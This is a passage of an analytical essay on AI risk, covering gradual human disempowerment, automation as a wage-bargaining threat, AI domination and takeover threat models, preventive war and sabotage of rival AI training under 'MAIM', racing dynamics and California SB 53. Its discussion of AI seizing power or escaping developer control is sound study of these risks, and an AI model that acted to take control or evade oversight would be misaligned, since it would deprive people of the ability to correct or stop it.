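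In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and consumers can afford it because about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and firms would produce for whoever received it instead. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, workers moved to other jobs, but AI might be able to do those jobs too.

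People might not feel poorer at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and one that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by machines would need its citizens even less. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has earned large sums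 from oil for decades and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work and to serve in the army.

Dependence on AI could also weaken human influence over culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can also write, recommend and repeat ideas, and might keep an idea going however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, their articles became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the writing, so the example shows how AI could help spread a pattern of behavior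 but not that a harmful pattern would prevail.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would correct one another. If wages disappeared, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. AI companies would also have the money to lobby and advertise against the tax.

### Which steps require actual replacement

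Most of these changes can happen only after AI has taken over a great deal of work, but two can begin earlier.

| What gives people influence | When they lose it | Must AI replace people first? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and spending | AI does most paid work | Yes |
| Taxes | AI produces most taxable income | Yes |
| Service in the police and armed forces | Machines can keep order without them | Yes, in the security forces |
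| Making and spreading culture | AI does most of both | Yes |
| Strikes | Employers have an AI alternative | No |
| Education and training | Firms and families expect AI to take the jobs | No |

People may stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to do accountancy in ten years has little reason to spend four years learning it. Fewer accountants then qualify, which gives firms more reason to use AI.

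The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, finds the economic part of the argument plausible but notes that it assumes three things: AI becomes able to do most cognitive tasks better than people, employers actually automate a large majority of valuable work, and people fail to keep high-level control of the AI that does it. Employers were nowhere near that level of automation in 2026. So even the stronger form of the deployment view is roughly right for this kind of catastrophe.

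Capability still matters because it creates pressure to deploy AI. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that lets it spread. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect legal limits on AI's influence to delay the loss of human influence at best. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

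### Owners, aligned AI and early warnings

One objection is that people will own the AI, so even if it earned all the income, they could spend that income as they liked. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection and guesses, without a calculation, that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a far higher estimate, also not calculated, from the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control to it and die out as a result.

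Ownership may protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that existing owners can lose their power, but since that power went to other people, it is weak evidence that power would end up with no one. Owners also rely on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and AI might largely run both by then.

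If the objection is right, a small group of human owners would control the economy, and most other people would still have reason to worry. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers this the neglected danger, though he calls the worst version a "tail risk", an unlikely extreme. He argues that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent revolution when the rich still needed workers. In his view, once AI and robots could supply labour, inventions and military strength, elites would have a reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income.

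*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, that an aligned AI might run things better, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be "a grave mistake". This is persuasive if "aligned" means that the AI pursues what is good for people in general. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that is aligned in the narrower sense of doing what its designer or employer intends. If a thousand companies each had an AI that raised profits as intended, and each cut its staff and lobbied against taxes, the result might still be one that hardly anybody wanted.

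One question in the same post is why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. Slow change gives more warning than a sudden takeover, and voters who noticed wages falling could demand a share of AI profits while employers and governments still needed them. But the warning might come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so voters would be richest shortly before they lost their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of output and of major corporate decisions, which could give an earlier warning than wages.

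Each of these hopes relies on one institution to protect people from another. A later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different cup. An economist trusts the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist trusts voters' economic power to discipline the state. But all of these institutions would need people less at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who looks at only one institution, but it doesn't prove that they will all fail. Institutions that serve people well today could also strengthen one another, and the outcome depends on whether that happens faster than their need for people declines.

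*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume too much about how well institutions already work. Their framework depends on institutions that serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If governments and markets are worse than that today, people have less influence to lose, and remedies that rely on those institutions are less likely to work.

### Replacement as a bargaining threat

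Strikes are in the table because people can lose influence to a machine that nobody uses. A simple wage bargain shows how.

Suppose a worker produces $50 an hour for an employer and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If they fail to agree on a wage, the worker takes the other job and the employer earns nothing from the empty post. Any wage between $20 and $50 leaves both better off than no agreement. If they have equal bargaining power and split the $30 gain evenly, the wage is $35.

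Now suppose an AI could do the same work for $25 an hour. The employer will no longer pay a person more than $25. Without the worker, the employer would still make $25 an hour by using the AI, so there is only $5 to split, and the wage falls to $22.50. The employer hires the worker anyway, because $22.50 is less than $25. In general,

wage = f + b × (c − f)

where f is what the worker could get elsewhere, c is the cost of the AI and b is the worker's share of the gain, here one half.

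| Cost of AI per hour | Wage per hour | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | $35 | The worker |
| $45 | $32.50 | The worker |
| $25 | $22.50 | The worker |
| $15 | No wage suits both | The AI |

In the first three rows, a survey would show no AI use, although the wage has fallen by more than a third. If other employers could use the same AI, the worker's other offers would get worse too. If f were $16 instead of $20, the wage would be $20.50.

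Other theories of bargaining give the threat less force. In some, an alternative affects the wage only if it is better than the deal on offer. The employer in the second row, who would have paid $35 anyway, gains nothing by threatening to use a $45 machine. The $25 machine still caps the wage at $25. The threat also has to be believable. If installing the AI would take a year, the job would be empty for that year, so the worker could ask for more.

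If every job were like this one, workers' share of output would fall from 70 per cent to 45 per cent without anyone being replaced. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which wages fall close to the cost of AI and workers' total purchasing power collapses even though they keep their jobs. It also points out that lower wages make automation less worthwhile. The threat of replacement can therefore slow replacement while still causing one of its main effects, lower income for workers. But the threat can't push a wage below what the worker could get elsewhere, so workers' income could fall close to nothing only if their alternatives were also worth almost nothing.

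### Evidence from wages

Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, use a model of the American economy to argue that the threat of automation can hold wages down "even if the technology is not actually adopted". In their model, an employer who fails to fill a post may be able to automate it in the next quarter. This possibility makes an empty post worth something to the employer, which strengthens the employer's bargaining position against the worker. The prospect of automation also encourages employers to create posts, so employment can rise while wages are held down.

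Fitted to data from 1985 to 2018, the model offers an explanation for the old puzzle of why job vacancies and unemployment swing much more than wages do. In a boom, competition for workers pushes wages up, but automation also becomes more attractive to employers, and the stronger threat of it holds wages back. If that threat stayed constant in the model, vacancies and unemployment would swing 36 per cent less relative to wages. This compares a varying threat with a constant one, so it doesn't show how much higher wages would be with no threat at all.

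Employers in Leduc and Liu's model automate about 10 per cent of their unfilled posts each quarter, or some 38 per cent a year, so the model does not test the effect of technology that is never used. Leduc and Liu also looked at real industries and found that when computers became cheaper, wages fell more where tasks were easier to automate, but the estimated effect was small and only weakly significant. Vacancies in those industries rose and unemployment fell, as the model predicts.

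Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found that American workers in jobs that machines could do earned less and gained less pay from experience. The effect was stronger where unions were stronger. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found almost the reverse in German manufacturing. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, greater exposure to robots went with greater employer power over workers in routine jobs. Both results could be right, since a union that has won high wages has more to lose and a weak one is less able to resist. But if both count as support, the theory makes no firm prediction about unions.

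According to Byambasuren, the threat is hard to measure separately because workers who keep their jobs after a firm first buys robots still have to worry about the next purchase. Comparing firms that have robots with firms that don't would therefore miss part of the threat.

The same difficulty affects the best recent evidence on AI. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares jobs near the top of the range of AI exposure with jobs near the bottom, in knowledge-intensive American industries such as finance and information, before and after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025 median wages in the highly exposed jobs had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. Starting wages had fallen by 10.8 per cent by 2026. People in exposed jobs also moved straight to another employer much less often, which suggests they had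 fewer good offers.

A bargaining threat would produce this pattern of lower pay, worse alternatives and the same number of jobs. However, a job's exposure to AI doesn't show whether the employer uses it. Azar and colleagues found that changes in workers' average education and experience do not explain the fall in wages, but employers might already have been using AI for some tasks and so been willing to pay less for the rest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports, by contrast, that AI has so far affected employment more than base pay. The wage evidence makes it plausible that the threat of automation lowers pay, but doesn't show that it does so before employers use AI.

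### From wages to political power

Citizens bargain with governments too, though less directly. Suppose a rail strike costs a government $100 million a day, so it should be willing to concede up to that much to end it. If AI could run half the trains from the first day, the strike would cost only $50 million a day, and the drivers could hope for only half as much. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that unions would lose leverage because of the "presence" of AI alternatives.

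The threat of automation works politically against strikers only if the substitute is ready from the first morning of the strike. Existing technology could replace London Underground drivers, wholly or in part, yet a drivers' strike can still stop the trains because a government can't install new signals and retrain its staff overnight. Somebody must already have bought, fitted and tested the substitute, even if it then stands idle. This is a kind of deployment that a survey of AI use could easily miss.

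The same is true of soldiers. A president whose army might refuse to fire on protesters gains nothing from knowing that AI could in principle control a robot army. If the army already has the robots, the president may never need to use them, because the officers know that refusing would no longer save the protesters. This kind of pressure requires AI in the armed forces but not in offices and factories, so it fits the weaker form of the deployment view.

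A government can threaten to replace a striking driver with a machine that isn't yet in use, but that machine generates no tax revenue until it is used. Until AI produces a large share of the country's income, the government depends on taxing what its citizens earn. That dependence may be the strongest protection people have against losing political influence early.

Political bargains also change more slowly than wages. An employer can offer new staff less next month, whereas pensions and voting rights are written into law. People who expect to lose their leverage can use it while they have it, for example by demanding a guaranteed share of AI profits. But governments can repeal guarantees, and by then citizens may be unable to defend them through strikes or revolt.

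The argument about wages applies only partly to politics. AI that could replace strikers, officials and soldiers can weaken their bargaining position before it is deployed. But undeployed AI can't free a government from needing taxpayers, and it doesn't take away citizens' votes.

### Power held but not used

Some philosophers, most famously Philip Pettit, think people can lose their freedom to a power that nobody uses or threatens to use. On Pettit's view, a slave is dominated even if his owner is kind and never gives him an order, because he can do as he likes only while the owner allows it, and the owner could change his mind at any time.

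In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people should want to avoid being dominated by AI even if it never uses its power. On this view, an AI that can control people already dominates them, however well it behaves.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over the players is legitimate because they have agreed to it and it is for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because AI has taken the land and energy they need. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. One kind can occur without the others. If AI left people the Earth and settled the rest of the galaxy, people could live very well and still be disenfranchised,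 because they would have no say in most of what civilisation did.

Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power, whereas the argument Kulveit and colleagues make doesn't require a seizure. He argues that even a successful seizure might not lead to the worst outcomes. An AI has a reason to rule people only if it is strong enough to do so and still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most likely if AI systems have goals that are unlimited in time and scale, such as making as much money as possible forever. Bales considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative and the matter unsettled.

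Domination through unused power requires far fewer assumptions, since it doesn't depend on the AI having goals that require anything from people. It might therefore seem to establish the capability view easily, because if the ability to control people is enough for domination, a sufficiently capable model would dominate humanity as soon as its developer finished training it.

But "able to control people" can mean either already having power over them or being able to acquire it. A model under test might be so good at hacking and persuasion that it could probably gain control of a country's power grid within a month, but it does not control the grid now, and its developer could still switch it off. Similarly, a popular general who could probably win a coup does not yet rule the country, because his officers might refuse to follow him or the police might arrest him first. If the ability to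 acquire power counted as domination, every talented conspirator would dominate everyone else, and the word would mean very little.

Unlike an AI that is only capable of running the power grid, one that already runs it could cut off a city without first having to persuade or defeat anyone. Even if it never does, the residents have electricity only as long as it continues to behave well.

The difference between an AI that has control and one that lacks it depends on how hard it would be for the second to gain it. A person with the only key to an armoury is almost as powerful as a person holding a gun. If a model were certain to escape and nobody could stop it afterwards, it would hardly matter that it had not yet done so. A proponent of the capability view could say that a superintelligent model would be in that position while still on its developer's computers. But that is a claim about how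 easily AI could overcome people's defences, and Pettit's account of freedom does nothing to support it.

Bales's own case concerns AI that has control. He thinks domination through unused power is likely if AI systems become sufficiently capable and numerous, people hand them crucial military and economic systems, and the AI then uses those systems to gain wealth, technology and political power. These conditions include substantial deployment. Even then, he does not think domination is certain, because AI systems might set up institutions that limit their own power over people.

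Whether such domination would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether people could end it. If engineers could take back the power grid in an afternoon, the loss of control would not last. But if they had forgotten how to run it, or if the AI could stop them, humanity would have lost control of something it can't live without, even if the electricity still worked. Bales allows that some people will deny that an AI disempowers anyone by having power it doesn't use, and they would say that nothing bad had happened yet. On Pettit's view, the loss would begin when people could no longer take back control, and they might not notice it at the time.

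## Danger from expecting AI to automate the economy

Governments, investors and AI companies act on what they expect AI to do, so their expectations could cause harm before any AI can automate the economy, and even if none ever does. The worst possibility is a war between nuclear powers, started by a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless.

### Why a state might fight before its rival grows strong

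War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so they misjudge each other. They may also not trust each other to keep a deal, because nobody can force them to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

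Fearon uses the commitment problem to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise that it will stay moderate, but both sides know it will have reason to demand more once it is strong. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" later. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or wants war for its own sake.

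In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He does not think it produced the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

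### A two-stage example

Suppose two states want control of something worth 1 unit now and 9 units in the future. If they fight now, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning all of it for good, and each side loses 1 unit to the war. If they wait, one state will build much better AI, and the other's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent.

By fighting now, the declining state can expect

0.5 × (1 + 9) − 1 = 4

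To keep the peace, the rising state could give up everything it wants in the present, worth 1 unit. Its promises about the future are harder to believe. Once it is strong, it could fight and expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 units, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. It can credibly leave its rival at most 9 − 7.1 = 1.9 units. The best peaceful offer is therefore

1 + 1.9 = 2.9

This is less than 4, so the declining state attacks. Even 2.9 is a generous estimate. If the stronger state makes the demands, as Fearon assumes, it can take all 9 future units, because the weaker state would lose more by fighting a war than it would gain from a 10 per cent chance of winning them.

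Both states lose by fighting because each expects 4 units from war, while peace would give them 10 to share. The table shows what would change this result.

| Change to the example | War now | Best peaceful offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.9 | War |
| The chance of victory falls only to 30% | 4 | 4.7 | Peace |
| War costs each side 2 units | 3 | 3.9 | Peace |
| The future is worth only 4 units | 1.5 | 2.4 | Peace |
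| The rising state can make binding promises | 4 | 6 | Peace |

Under the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the rising state's expected payoff from war increases from 4 to 7.1. This shift of 3.1 is larger than the 2 that the two sides save by not fighting.

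A state whose power grows slowly can placate its rival with a series of small concessions. If AI takes decades to change the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and changes armies just as slowly, the shift in power in any one year may be small enough for concessions to offset. Slow diffusion would then make war less likely as well as delaying the benefits of AI.

The calculation depends only on what the declining state believes will happen, so a false forecast would have the same effect as a true one if its leaders believed it. Suppose they are unsure about the forecast, and think their chance of victory will stay at 50 per cent if it is wrong. With the original numbers, they would attack only if they were at least about 70 per cent confident that it was right.

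### Sabotage of a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control what it builds. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. The paper predicts that rivals will sabotage the project before either can happen.

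Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because neither would survive. A worried state would begin by spying. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly spoil the training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

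The two-stage example shows why sabotage is tempting. Keeping the odds even throughout the future would be worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 units to the declining state. If nobody retaliated, an operation that used up 0.2 units would be worth trying even with a 6 per cent chance of success. But if it delayed the rival for only a tenth of that future, the gain would shrink to 0.36 units, and the operation would need a better than even chance of success.

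Such an attack would come during training, before there was a finished model to store or deploy. It would be a catastrophe only if it led to a war that killed people on an enormous scale. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that states expecting sabotage will not dare to seek dominance, and that superintelligence will arrive later as a result. They accept that keeping this stability would require governments to make clear how they would respond to each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistook an ordinary chatbot service for a bid for dominance.

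They mention two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. These cases show that clever people can persuade themselves to support preventive war, but also that governments tend to hold back.

### What leaders would have to believe

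A government could expect AI to do most human work and still see no reason to attack anyone. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' views into three groups in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Under the *dominance doctrine*, whoever first builds superintelligence can easily neutralise every opponent. Under the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over some or most human tasks without letting one country prevail over the rest.

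Only leaders who hold one of the first two doctrines have a strong reason for a preventive attack. Leaders who expect replacement think a rival could become richer, but not that it could dictate terms. Amadori and colleagues surveyed experts' statements, so their paper doesn't show which doctrine any government holds.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the same question in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

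The two-stage example suggests one reason for the finding about monopolies. A state with a monopoly might expect its chance of victory to fall from 90 to 50 per cent once its rival catches up. The drop is 40 points, as before, but fighting immediately would be worth 8 units to the monopolist and the best peaceful offer 6.5. The gap in favour of war is 1.5 units, compared with 1.1 before, because the monopolist is so likely to win.

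Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes from RAND's work that people who persuade governments that AI will be immensely powerful might make war more likely (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). According to the later version of that work, which he quotes, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the frontrunner's advantage to last. Keeping governments uninformed also seems crazy to Clark, and he does not claim to have resolved the dilemma.

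### Reasons to doubt that states would attack

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power enough. In his paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that great wealth no longer lets a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has a minuscule economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

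AI could overcome nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time, with no chance to rehearse. The enemy could add decoys or choose its methods at random. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle bombs in the way people smuggle drugs. In terms of the example, a nuclear power's prospects would fall much less than from 50 to 10 per cent, and the losses from war would be far more than 1 unit, each of which favours peace.

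This is a strong objection to the idea that a nuclear power would choose all-out war, but a weaker one to the idea that it would choose limited sabotage. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another of the papers, points out that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and that the victim may not be able to tell who was responsible. Mueller also argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. If a government wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, Fearon's reasoning would not stop it from attacking.

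Leaders might also fail to notice a rival's progress. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi notes that superintelligence is much harder to define and recognise than a nuclear bomb. Data centres are large and visible today, but a state willing to sacrifice some efficiency might hide or disperse its work. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a republished summary of RAND's work, uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger they can't measure. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the same collection as Fearon, considers a long period of ambiguity the main danger. She thinks a faster, more open race might be safer because each side would know where the other stood.

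Even leaders who noticed might not believe the forecasts or act on them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises that MAIM requires, the first of which is that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to let the Americans go first and then copy them. In that case, sabotaging American research would be counterproductive, because they would want to steal it.

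North Korea's nuclear program gives some support to these doubts, since North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it. thezvi points out that states rarely carry out preventive strikes, even when these would make strategic sense, and that a few months of sabotage may achieve little. These are reasons to think war is unlikely, but they also undermine the hope that MAIM would hold back superintelligence, because a state that does not expect sabotage has no reason to slow down.

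### Whether to protect data centres

Proposals for reducing the danger conflict over whether to fortify data centres. The RAND researchers whom Clark quotes recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker would gain little by hitting any one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI.

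Each side has identified a real problem with the other's proposal. Leaving data centres exposed encourages attacks. But moving them underground gives a rival a reason to strike during construction, before they are out of reach. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual. Once the data centres were finished, a rival that still expected to become helpless would have lost its easiest alternative to war. Mueller concludes that a state can't both maximise its protection and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

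Another approach is to reduce the shift in power. Fearon (1995) notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. With AI, this might mean sharing technology. That would ease a rival's fear of being left behind, but Mueller warns that it would also make the rival more capable of attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster instead of on winning the race. They favour more resilient AI infrastructure and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

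### Hurrying because of what a rival might gain

Expecting AI to be enormously valuable can also make developers careless. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies are already doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The feedback loop in AI research would be especially tempting because it might turn a small lead into a decisive one.

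They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The scientists calculated that the risk was lower than that and went ahead with the test.

A state may hurry even if it would prefer everyone to go slowly. According to a RAND study, the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose, as an invented example, that leaders rate a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and losing the race as a loss of 20. If both states hurry or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. A state that hurries alone wins nine times in ten. Each state that hurries adds a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe that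 would hit both. The table gives one state's expected loss, so lower numbers are better.

| This state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 22 |
| Hurry | 7 | 19 |

Hurrying is better in both columns, so both states hurry, and each loses 19 instead of the 10 it would lose if both were careful. If hurrying added a 10 per cent risk instead of 5, being careful would be better in both columns. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. But leaders will accept more danger if they expect the winner to gain more. If they rated losing the race at 50 instead of 20, they would hurry even at a 10 per cent risk.

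People in simulated crises have behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise face no consequences if they are wrong, so real officials might be more cautious.

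A government can start a preventive war over AI that never works, but a developer who hurries and gets careless can lose control only of an AI that is actually capable. Expecting AI to automate the economy therefore makes a catastrophic loss of control more likely but isn't enough to cause one.

### Saving and interest rates

Expected automation could also affect the economy long before AI does the work. In the standard economic model of saving, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, the interest rate after inflation is

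r = ρ + θ × g

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 5 per cent gives 6 per cent.

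Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they might not live to spend the money. In the model, a 2 per cent yearly chance that everyone dies adds about 2 percentage points to the interest rate. Companies borrowing to build data centres would raise it further.

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would instead push interest rates down, because they would save for the years without wages. The overall effect depends on whether people expect to share in the growth. If they expect most of the gains to go to a few owners, rates could stay low even though everyone expects the economy to boom.

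A sudden change in expectations could do serious damage. If the long-term interest rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years would fall in value from about $41 to $17. Banks and pension funds that held such bonds would lose heavily, and governments would pay more to borrow. Bitcoin's fall after the cryptography findings of December 2026 shows how fast a price can react to a danger that may not exist. A financial crisis could add to the other dangers, though it would not be a catastrophe in itself. For example, an AI company with large debts might rush out a product to repay them.

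There was little sign of this in 2026. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker classed long-term interest rates as neutral. Investors may not have expected explosive growth, or they may have expected it but workers' fears cancelled out the effect on rates. The interest rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Talks between the United States and China give some evidence of what the two governments now expect. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The dialogue's name is weaker evidence than it seems, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In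 A Name?* (November 2026).

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

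Both governments evidently think AI could become dangerous enough to need their presidents' attention. Their concern with human control is closer to the extinction doctrine than to the replacement doctrine, though a government might want people in charge of weapons simply to avoid accidents. Neither side's statements show that it expects superintelligence soon or would attack to stop the other from building it.

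The incident channel may be the most useful result. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this helps saboteurs avoid detection. A government could also blame a rival for an accident, and a quick way to ask the rival about it might prevent retaliation. The agreement on military decisions, if there was one, would not stop either country from gaining a decisive lead, so the commitment problem would remain. Friendly words are also not very convincing by themselves. In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders took this for a bluff, because Russia would have had reason to say it whether or not it meant to fight.

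## Whether rules should apply when AI is capable or when it is deployed

Governments have made few binding international agreements on AI, but some already regulate the companies that build it. Each of these rules has a trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. The trigger could be the amount of computation used to train a model, its score on a test of ability, its use by the developer's own staff, its release to customers, or its use in a particular sector. The last two might be enough if the deployment view is right, but they could come too late if the capability view is right.

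A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an American company with offices in California and Paris trains a model with 10^27 operations. The model can do most of the company's AI research. The company uses it only for this research and gives outsiders no access to it. Last year the company earned $20 billion from older models.

### State laws in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" developer of such models as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties fall on large developers. Neither threshold depends on what the model can do or on whether anyone uses it.

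A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. "Catastrophic" here means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This is a lower threshold than elsewhere in this debate.

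A company that deploys a model must also publish a report on it. But the law defines "deploy" as giving a third party access, so use by the company's own staff doesn't count. The hypothetical company would have to publish a framework and to report confidentially to the state, but the public might never learn that the model existed. The law also wouldn't forbid the company to run the model. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can then hold it to them.

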